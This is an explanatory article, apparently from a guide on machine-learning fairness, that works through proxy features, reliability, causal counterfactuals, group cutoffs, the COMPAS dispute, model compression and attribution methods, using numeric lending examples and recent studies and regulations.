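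An auditor can measure all this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the rest of the data. Ceccon and colleagues did so for their seven datasets and scored the results by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Postcode alone scores 0.80 in the example city. Predicting patients' sex from chest X-rays gave an AUC of 0.998. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in a table of American incomes and only 0.69 for race in the reoffending data. The researchers then removed the most revealing features from the tables one by one, retraining each time. As the AUC fell, biased labels harmed the disadvantaged group less.

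Measures that average over a whole population can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) built an artificial feature with a value that only 1% of people had. In the strongest version, 92% of those people belonged to the group in question, compared with 20% of the whole population, yet the AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. On real census data, birth in the United States scored higher than birth in China, India or Vietnam on mutual information, another average measure, as an indicator of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

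Sharma, who works for the American lender Upstart, therefore looks for the most revealing value of each feature and flags the feature if the group's share there reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

π is the group's share of the population. B is the strength of evidence required: how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Fixing B treats small and large groups alike, whereas a flat rule of "95% from one group" would demand a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

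Postcode in the example city has a B of 0.8/0.2 = 4. At a required B of 19, which Sharma uses for the artificial data, the threshold is 95% and postcode passes as harmless, although it produces a selection ratio of 0.25. At a required B of 3, which Sharma uses on Californian census data, the threshold is 75% and postcode fails. The lender chooses the required B, so a pass means little unless that value is known.

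Neither kind of test shows whether the network uses the information about group membership in its features. If the output weight on h2 were 0, postcode would still predict group membership equally well but would not affect any decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test that comes closer, in which the second model predicts a person's group from how much each feature contributed to the decision. This test can detect a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, leaving approval rates equal.

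### Features measured less accurately for one group

Two groups can repay equally well and still get different predictions, if the lender's file is more accurate for one of them. A repayment record built from twenty past loans is steadier than one built from two. Statisticians use "reliability" for the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between people; the rest is noise. The best straight-line estimate of someone's true value is

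estimate = group mean + reliability × (measured value − group mean)

An applicant who scores 10 points above the mean gets an estimate 9 points above it if the score's reliability is 0.9, and 5 points above it if the reliability is 0.5. A network that can tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies, will learn a smaller weight for the noisier group because that lowers the loss, so the difference arises without anyone making a mistake. Applicants from that group who score below the mean benefit, since a score 10 points below it becomes an estimate 5 points below instead of 9.

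With a high cutoff, though, the harm to strong applicants matters most. Suppose true values follow the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the lender accepts applicants whose estimates are at least 10 points above the mean. It then accepts 14.6% of the well-measured group and 7.9% of the other, a ratio of 0.54, even though the groups' true values are distributed identically.

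Hiding group membership from the model doesn't fix this problem. If the groups are equal in size and the model must use the same weight for everyone, the best weight is 0.64. Noise makes extreme measurements more common in the poorly measured group, so 13.6% of that group now passes, compared with only 7.0% of the well-measured group. Under the four-fifths rule, this is evidence of adverse impact against the well-measured group. Yet an applicant whose true value is 20 points above the mean passes 91% of the time in the well-measured group and only 67% of the time in the poorly measured one. The selection ratio doesn't reflect this harm because weak applicants whose measurements are too high take the places of strong applicants whose measurements are too low. Better records for the poorly measured group would help whether or not the model uses group membership.

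### A missing feature hands its weight to a proxy

Now suppose repayment depends on savings. In both the north and the south of the city, 90% of applicants with savings repay, compared with 40% of those without. In the north 70% of applicants have savings, and in the south 30% do. A simple model without a sigmoid, given both savings and postcode, learns a weight of 0.5 on savings and 0 on postcode.

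Without the savings column, the model can at best predict each district's average, which is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75 in the north and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 in the south. Postcode now has a weight of 0.20, which is the missing feature's weight times the difference in the share of people with savings between the districts (0.5 × 0.4). With a decision cutoff of 0.6, the lender refuses every southerner, including those with savings, who would repay nine times in ten, and accepts every northerner, including those without savings, who would repay four times in ten.

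If the lender deletes postcode, everyone scores 0.65 and gets a loan. If it adds savings instead, postcode's weight returns to 0, and the lender approves 70% of northerners and 30% of southerners. The ratio of those rates, 0.43, still fails the four-fifths rule, but the people refused are now those less likely to repay. Collecting more data about people can therefore sometimes remove a proxy's influence, even though privacy rules and common sense about fairness tend to favour collecting less.

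### Features that nobody chose

The early layers of a network that processes text or images turn each word or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training on large amounts of text gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, and later layers use these numbers as features. Such a network has no "income" or "postcode" column that someone could inspect and delete.

In an example with invented numbers, the second entry in a word's embedding is 0.8 for "he" and −0.8 for "she". "Rugby" might end up at 0.4 and "netball" at −0.4, purely because of the sentences people use them in. A hiring network trained on the CVs of mostly male recruits could then learn a weight of 0.5 on the second entry. "Netball" would lower an applicant's total by 0.2, even if no CV in the hiring data mentioned netball. The association came from the embedding, which the employer may well have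 got from another company.

The classic case is an experimental Amazon program for rating job applicants. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the program had been trained on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but couldn't guarantee that the program wouldn't penalise others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. It didn't publish the model, so the case is better evidence that there are always more terms to delete than of how any particular weight arose.

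Language models have since made the list of possible proxies much longer. According to Sharma, Hofmann and colleagues found that these models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Sharma suggests screening incoming text for signs of group membership and rewriting it, perhaps into standard English, before the model reads it, but adds that researchers have done little to check whether this preserves the meaning. Applicants might also reasonably object to a bank rewriting their letters.

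### A lender that left the sensitive attributes out

A credit-scoring study from July 2026 shows the size of the problem at one company. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. The models did not receive the sensitive attributes. Alcarva compared selection rates for a marginalised subgroup, defined by ethnicity and social position together, with those for other applicants. AUC here measures how well a model ranks applicants by their risk of default:

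| Model | AUC | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Even the logistic regression fell well short of the four-fifths threshold. Among people who repaid, it approved the subgroup 16.5 percentage points less often, so correctly refusing bad risks does not explain the whole gap. The neural network predicted better but had a wider gap. This may be because a larger model can infer group membership from more combinations of features, or because the network was better at detecting a real difference in risk, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

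Both repairs use the sensitive attribute during training. Reweighing gives some past cases more weight than others, so that group and label are no longer connected. In the ten loan files, the groups are north and south. Six of the ten applicants got loans, so without a connection each group would have three approvals and two refusals. The north has four approvals and one refusal, and the south has two approvals and three refusals. Dividing the expected counts by the actual counts gives weights of 3/4 for an approved northerner, 2 for a refused one, 3/2 for an approved southerner and 2/3 for a refused one. When the model is trained on the weighted files, it gives everyone a score of 0.6, and the postcode weight drops from 1.79 to 0. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the group from the first network's output, and penalises the first network whenever the prediction is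 correct.

Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That seems true of this lender, since the debiased model still ranked applicants better than the untreated logistic regression. But the study covers only one lender in one region and uses one definition of the disadvantaged subgroup. Missing repayment labels for refused applicants may also have affected the results.

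The logistic regression's published Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, is 0.162. That is worse than the 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129 that would result from giving every applicant the average default rate. Rebalancing the data before training could explain this and wouldn't harm the ranking that AUC measures, but the poor Brier score is a reason not to read the model's outputs as literal chances of default.

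### Exclude the protected attribute, or use it?

The case for excluding protected characteristics rests partly on principle. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union banned insurers from pricing by sex. No one disputed that women have fewer car accidents, but the court held that a difference in price may not rest on a protected characteristic even when statistics justify it. Insurers that can't price by sex must charge the safer sex for part of the other's risk, and the court accepted that result.

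Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs can reduce the difference between groups' predictions, but a lender can't know by how much without having the attribute to check. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, trained models with and without the attribute on four sets of student records. Deleting it roughly halved the difference in two of them, reduced it somewhat in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by staff of the French financial supervisor, call exclusion "largely obsolete" because AI models can rebuild the missing attribute from income, contract type, banking history and address. Given Kim and Kim's results, that is a little too strong.

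Many proposals therefore keep the attribute out of the decision and use it only for training and auditing. European data protection law restricted this use. Chhun and colleagues explain that the law prohibits most processing of data on racial origin, religion or health, but treats age and sex as ordinary personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, calls the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest" and widens the exception for this work. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers companies that use those systems and makers and users of other AI.

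Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the sensitive data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January for a limit of strict necessity, and the final text contains one. Outside high-risk systems, the article creates no duty to look for bias. Credit scoring is high-risk, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the duties on such systems.

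According to Sharma, disparate treatment generally means using demographic information or proxies for it to make decisions. This matters more to American lenders now that the federal credit regulation has dropped the effects test. But they rarely know an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address, which are themselves proxies. Errors in these estimates make a real proxy look weaker than it is, so Sharma recommends lowering the threshold for flagging one.

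### When a proxy is also a good predictor

Income is correlated with race and sex in many countries, and it also bears on whether someone can repay a loan. For Barocas and Selbst, the core problem is that relevant criteria may also "serve as reliable proxies for class membership". In their view, the only way to stop decisions from systematically disadvantaging a protected group is to accept less accurate decisions overall. Chhun and colleagues list income among the economic factors that can lawfully justify a refusal and, on the next page, among the proxies that can reconstruct a protected attribute.

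Under one definition, from the US Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B repay, wherever they live. In the example city, 76% of northerners and 64% of southerners then repay, so postcode predicts repayment in the city as a whole. But it predicts nothing within each group, so it is a proxy by this definition. If northerners within each group repaid more often than southerners, it would not be a proxy.

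Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve's definition judges a feature by a single prediction task and ignores how strongly the feature reveals the group. Almost any feature with a little predictive value of its own passes under that definition, whereas even a very useful feature can fail Sharma's test. Sharma therefore has to allow for credit scores, which clearly differ between demographic groups but are accepted by industry agreement, and suggests using such features to set how much evidence B should require. This is practical, but it makes the test depend on what the industry already accepts.

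*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves, within its logical framework, that no feature is a proxy unless background knowledge links the protected attribute to other features. The network's formulas would be the same in a city where both groups were spread evenly across postcodes, but postcode would then carry no information about group membership.

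Ferrara's approach is to choose the legitimate features, then test whether a ranking still depends on group among people who match on those features. This separates explained from unexplained differences well enough, but someone has to decide which features are legitimate. A lender who includes income has decided that it isn't responsible for unequal pay. If it excludes income, it takes responsibility for unequal pay across the whole labour market and will make some loans that people can't repay.

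Adjusting a proxy may be an alternative to keeping or deleting it. Sharma trains a small model to shift the values of a suspect feature until no single value reveals group membership. In the Californian data, low education was a proxy for one racial category, and deleting education cut the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. In one version, adjusting the feature instead avoided about three-quarters of that loss, while the group's share at the most revealing education level fell from 29% to 16%. The method adjusts one feature at a time, so it does not address the combinations of weak proxies that a network is best at exploiting.

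### Would the decision have changed?

A twin comparison on group membership is impossible in the example network, because the network has no group input to switch. If the lender added one with a weight of 0, switching it would change nothing, so the network would pass the test while still approving 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The test doesn't detect this gap because it holds postcode fixed, even though someone may live in the south because they belong to group B.

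Counterfactual fairness, a definition by Kusner and colleagues, asks whether the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group from the start. Kim and Kim write it as

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, A is the group and X is the person's features. The arrow means setting the group to a value and letting everything that depends on it change too. Only the background causes that the group does not affect stay the same, so the common paraphrase "other things being equal" is misleading.

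Answering the question takes a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature comes about. A very simple one for the example city gives each person a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that stands for everything else that influences where they live. Members of group A live in the north if u is below 0.8, and members of group B if it is below 0.2. Suppose the refused southern applicant belongs to group B. The calculation has three steps:

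1. Infer the background from the facts. She lives in the south, so her u lies between 0.2 and 1.
2. Set her group to A and leave u alone.
3. Work out the features and the decision again. She would now live in the north if her u were between 0.2 and 0.8, which has a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Her chance of getting the loan rises from 0 to 0.75, so the network is not counterfactually fair to her. If being in group B had also lowered her income by 0.15, she would get the loan at either address, because 0.75 is exactly what a southerner needs.

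The verdict depends on those equations, which can't be confirmed from the loan files. The groups may live apart only because their grandparents arrived in different decades and settled where housing was cheap. If a modeller treats that history as a background cause, unaffected by group, then changing the applicant's group in the model leaves her in the south with her loan refused, and the same network counts as fair. The shares of 80% and 20% are equally consistent with both sets of equations.

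Kim and Kim had a published causal model for only one of their four datasets. For the others they let an algorithm infer one from the data, then trained models without any feature that depended on the protected attribute. They measured how far apart the groups' predictions lay, with 0 meaning identical distributions:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Attribute used | Attribute deleted | Causal correction |
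|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades, race and sex | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Open University results, disability | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| School mathematics, sex | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| School Portuguese, sex | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The correction reduced bias much more than deletion did in three of the four cases. In mathematics, it also made the neural network much less accurate. The typical error rose from 2.3 to 4.2 points on a twenty-point scale, largely, it seems, because the corrected model no longer had the students' two earlier grades. The correction removed these grades because, in the inferred causal model, sex influences study time and study time influences grades. A teacher might well consider a first-term grade the fairest evidence about a student, but the correction excluded it on the basis of a graph that an algorithm inferred from the records of 395 pupils.

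## Thresholds inside the network and at the final decision

A neuron threshold can make a feature count for one applicant and not for another. In the example network, a southerner's income alone can never exceed h2's threshold. If both twins' incomes rise by 0.1, z therefore rises by 0.4 for the northern twin but by only 0.2 for the southern twin.

### Moving a neuron threshold

Suppose an engineer keeps every weight fixed and changes only h2's bias term. The twins still have an income of 0.6 and a repayment record of 0.5:

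| Bias term of h2 | North: h2 | North: z | South: h2 | South: z | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | neither |
| −1.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | northerner |
| −1 (original) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | northerner |
| −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 | −0.3 | northerner |
| −0.45 | 1.15 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | both |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | both |

The southerner needs −0.3 + 2 × (0.6 + bias term) to be at least 0, which happens once the bias term reaches −0.45. Her score doesn't change until the bias term rises above −0.6, so an engineer who tried only −0.8 would wrongly conclude that this bias term has nothing to do with her refusal. At −0.45 the twins get the same decision, although the difference between their z values has grown from 1.2 to 2.0. The network also selects many more northerners after the change, so across the earlier population of 2,000 applicants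 the ratio of selection rates rises only from 0.45 to 0.46.

For any neuron of the form ReLU(w1x1 + w3x3 + b) with a positive w1, income has an effect only when

x1 > (−b − w3x3) / w1

In h2 the right-hand side is 1 for southerners and 0 for northerners, so postcode determines whether income counts. A logistic regression on the same inputs can't do this, because its weight on postcode adds the same amount to every northerner's z, and extra income changes z by the same amount in both halves of the city.

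The threshold also limits what training can correct. Because h2 passes back no gradient when its output is zero, only northern files can change its incoming weights and bias term, no matter how many southerners repaid in full.

### One cutoff, two groups

Ordinary training does not take the decision cutoff into account, but *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that the cutoff determines the accuracy of the system in use and the result of any fairness audit of its decisions. A cutoff of 0.5 is best when the scores are true probabilities and both kinds of error are equally harmful. If a default costs the lender 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even probability of repayment is 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6.

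Take two groups of 100 applicants, each with scores of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Share who repay, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50 | 20% |

These scores are calibrated, which means that within each group, the share of people with a given score who repay equals that score. The base rate, the share of the whole group who would repay, is 59% in group A (40 + 15 + 4 people) and 41% in group B (16 + 15 + 10).

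An auditor who knows all the outcomes can compute three more rates. The true-positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan. The false-positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approved applicants who repay.

| | A, cutoff 0.6 | B, cutoff 0.6 | A, cutoff 0.4 | B, cutoff 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
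| True-positive rate | 68% | 39% | 93% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 7% | 61% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 69% | 62% |

The weights are the same in both halves of the table. Lowering the cutoff narrows the gap in true-positive rates from 29 points to 18 and widens the gap in false-positive rates from 18 to 29, so whether the lender has become fairer depends on which gap one looks at. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports the same pattern in a trained model. As the cutoff rose, the gap in false-positive rates shrank towards zero while the gap in false-negative rates (the share of actual positives the model misses) grew towards one.

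A lender's budget sometimes determines its cutoff. If it lends to the applicants with the highest scores first, the cutoff is 0.6 with money for 70 loans and 0.4 with money for 130. The applicants and the network are the same in both cases, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.40 with 70 loans and 0.63 with 130. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) used FICO credit scores to study a more extreme case, in which applicants arrive one at a time and very few can be selected. The best cutoffs were close to the maximum score. Black people made up 12% of the applicants, and the chance of selecting a qualified Black applicant was almost zero, even under rules that required equal true-positive rates or equal selection rates.

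### Why precision and error rates can't all be equal

The rates in the table depend on one another. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates, and N for the size of the group. The approved applicants then consist of TPR × p × N repayers and FPR × (1 − p) × N defaulters. Precision fixes the ratio of defaulters to repayers among them at (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

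and therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A at a cutoff of 0.6 this gives 0.59/0.41 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.68 = 0.24, as in the table.

If both groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate, everything on the right side of the formula is equal except p/(1 − p), which is 1.44 for group A and 0.69 for group B. Group A's false-positive rate must therefore be about twice group B's, regardless of the network's internal structure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that equal precision rules out equal error rates when base rates differ. The exception is a precision of 100%, where no defaulter gets a loan and both false-positive rates are 0.

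Moving the cutoff doesn't get round the problem, and neither does abolishing it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups (in the language of loans). A short calculation shows why this fails. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so if repayers average r and defaulters average d,

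p × r + (1 − p) × d = p, which means d = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same r and d only if r is 1 and d is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the example, repayers average 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B, and defaulters average 0.46 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can be nearly met only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

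Calibration doesn't even guarantee equal precision. At a cutoff of 0.4, precision is 69% in group A and 62% in group B, because a larger share of A's approved applicants come from the top band. For anyone who prioritizes decisions that mean the same thing in each group, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for making them as accurate as possible.

### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over these measures became public through COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Their analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treats any score of 5 or more as higher risk. A positive is the unfavorable result here, so a false positive is a defendant rated higher risk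 who was not arrested again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both races, and that the unequal errors were a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions. A judge has no reason to read a flag differently for Black and white defendants, but would have one if the company made precision much lower for one group.

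ProPublica replied that this was true but left out the defendants' perspective. The program flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, while the shares arrested again were 51% and 39%. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Prior record explains only part of this gap. Chouldechova found that, in this group, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

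The two sides divide the same group by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who were flagged but not arrested again make up 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, and 37% of the Black defendants who were flagged. For white defendants the figures are 23% and 41%, so the Black rate is higher by the first measure and lower by the second. Even ProPublica's reply mistakenly describes the 45% as a share of "higher risk defendants".

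With base rates of 51% and 39%, Northpointe could not have equalised precision and both error rates. Chouldechova calculated that to give Black defendants the same false-positive rate and precision as white defendants, the program would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%. But the formula doesn't require a 21-point gap in false-positive rates. If precision and the true-positive rate had both been 90%, the same base rates would have given false-positive rates of about 11% and 6%. Much of the harm ProPublica found came from using a rather inaccurate score to make a yes-or-no division. That is a stronger criticism than the score's failure to equalise all three measures, which no score could have done.

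The base rates are open to question because they count arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) stresses that rearrest misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of both groups reoffended, but police arrested 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. Nobody knows the true figures, so we can't tell from the impossibility result whether the conflict in this case comes from differences in defendants' behaviour or in policing.

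*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision, which the company used in its defence, but hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates.

For rare outcomes the trouble is worse. Rearranging the formula gives

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to violent rearrest before trial, which has a base rate of 2 to 5%. If people who go on to be rearrested are three times as likely to be flagged as people who don't, only 6 to 14% of flags are correct. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because it changes their values without changing how people are ranked.

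### A different cutoff for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed adjusting the cutoff for each group without changing the trained model. Their main criterion, equal opportunity, requires the same true-positive rate in every group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan. A cutoff of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B brings the true-positive rates to 68% and 76%, and both selection rates to 50%.

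Equalised odds is a stricter criterion that also requires equal false-positive rates, and meeting it usually takes a lottery. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 0.8, plus a random draw from those who score 0.5: 4 of the 30 in group A and 26 of the 30 in group B. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 71% and a false-positive rate of 29%. Precision is 78% in group A and 63% in group B, a difference that follows from the formula.

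The lender pays for this. With a default costing 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, a single cutoff of 0.6 yields a profit of 56 − 1.5 × 14 = 35 units. The lottery yields 71 − 1.5 × 29 = 27.5. Hardt and colleagues made the same comparison with 301,536 credit scores from 2003, across four racial groups:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
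| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender so much because every group must be classified as inaccurately as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. The percentages are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast of a bank's losses, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a new loan.

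An obvious objection is that two people with the same score get different treatment. In the lottery, a score of 0.5 gives a member of group A a 13% chance and a member of group B an 87% chance. Hardt and colleagues reply that someone has to bear the burden of uncertain predictions, and that the lender, unlike the applicant, can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data. This reply is persuasive when the scores are less accurate for one group, but weaker in the score-band example, where a 0.5 means the same thing in both groups.

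Another reply is that a single cutoff may not hold everyone to the same standard. The example network has one cutoff, but the southern twin needs twice the income required of the northern twin, because the neuron threshold in h2 acts as a second cutoff. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that group-dependent rules may be possible even when the system never receives the protected attribute. This is a weak argument for adding another cutoff, though, because correcting h2 is the more direct repair.

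Borrowers can lose as well, because a default damages their credit, and 15 of the 30 people in group B who gain a loan when the cutoff drops to 0.4 will default. A lender can also equalize rates by treating people worse. If it turned away 21 of the 50 best applicants in group A, the true-positive rates would be equal at 39%, but nobody in group B would be better off. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) distinguishes criteria that only shrink the gap, and so allow the lender to do this, from a version named after the philosopher John Rawls, under which no group's acceptance rate goes down.

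A ratio close to 1 can hide this kind of result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted a model's decisions on data from the lender Lending Club. The model had been 2.8 times as likely to predict default for low-income borrowers. The adjustment brought that ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level.

Hardt and colleagues don't offer equal error rates as proof of fairness. They construct two cases in which scores, groups and outcomes have identical statistics, so no test based on those alone can tell the cases apart. In one case, the best score uses a stand-in for group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting cutoffs only when better features and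 more data are no longer an option.

American law already rules out many group-specific thresholds. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The CFPB's rule of April 2026 stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who might otherwise not get credit. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced on 29 October that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association were challenging the rule. Theirs is the second suit against it, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

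Some states are moving the other way, so lenders face conflicting demands. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the industry argues the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. A separate cutoff for each race is about the clearest example of such a choice. Changing the single cutoff that applies to everyone, or improving the data on the group the model predicts least accurately, doesn't raise the same problem.

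### Compression moves scores across the cutoff

Companies often shrink a trained network so that it runs on a phone or costs less. Pruning removes weights, quantization stores them with fewer digits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the large one. Suppose h2's bias term is −0.45, so that both twins get the loan, and quantization rounds it to −0.5. This lowers z by 0.1 for both twins. The northerner's z falls from 2.0 to 1.9 and she still gets the loan, but the southerner was close to the cutoff, so she is refused when hers falls from 0 to −0.1.

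Measurements on real networks show that the effect of compression on bias depends on the method. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), pruning half the weights of a speech recogniser more than doubled the difference between Black and Asian speakers in the time lost to captioning errors, while distillation mostly narrowed the differences between accents. Pruning may widen the gap by removing weights that matter mainly for kinds of speech that are rare in the training data, but this is a conjecture. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a similar result for programs that listen for a spoken command, where removing more than half the weights could sharply widen the gap between female and male speakers. It also cites cases in which compression weakened a model's link to protected attributes. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying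 in Fairness* (2026) calls the overall effect an open question, though two direct comparisons on language models found pruning riskier than quantization.

Compression can change a language model's bias about particular groups while leaving its average bias score nearly the same. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured how often models preferred stereotyped statements before and after compression. With one method that stores each weight in three bits, the preference rose by about 6 percentage points for statements about men and fell by about 4 for statements about women, while the overall score barely changed.

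## Tracing a decision back to its inputs

Running the network twice was enough to show how postcode affected the refused applicant's result. A lender whose network uses 300 features would need 300 such comparisons for every applicant, and more if features act together, as income and postcode do in h2. Researchers have therefore built methods that give every input a share of the result at once. They call this share an attribution, or credit.

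For the approved northern applicant, the credit these methods give postcode ranges from 0.28 to 2.0, though none of the methods contains an error. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent", and that a credit has no meaning without those assumptions.

The credits below divide up z, the total before the sigmoid, rather than the score. The reason, given in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), is that a sigmoid turns a total of 0 into 0.5, so a method that divided up the score would have 0.5 of credit to distribute even when the evidence for and against cancels exactly.

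### The gradient: what would a tiny change do?

The calculus that gives the slope of the loss for each weight during training also gives the slope of z for each input, ∂z/∂xi. This slope is how fast z changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a ReLU network, it can be calculated by multiplying the weights along each route from the input to z and adding up the products, leaving out any route that passes through a switched-off neuron.

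For the northern applicant, both hidden neurons are on. Income reaches z through both, so its slope is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. Repayment record and postcode each have a slope of 2. For the southern applicant, h2 is off, so the slopes are 2 for income, 2 for repayment record and 0 for postcode.

So the feature that lost her the loan gets 0. This is correct for tiny changes, because h2 doesn't respond until x3 reaches 0.4, and she doesn't get the loan until it reaches 0.55. But a postcode is either in the north or it isn't, so the effect of a tiny change doesn't tell her what she wants to know.

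In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat it as a basic flaw that a gradient can be zero for an input that affected the output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input and produced the whole output.

### Gradient × input and relevance: dividing up the output

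In a linear model, people often read off each feature's contribution as its weight times its value. Gradient × input does the same with slopes:

credit = xi × ∂z/∂xi

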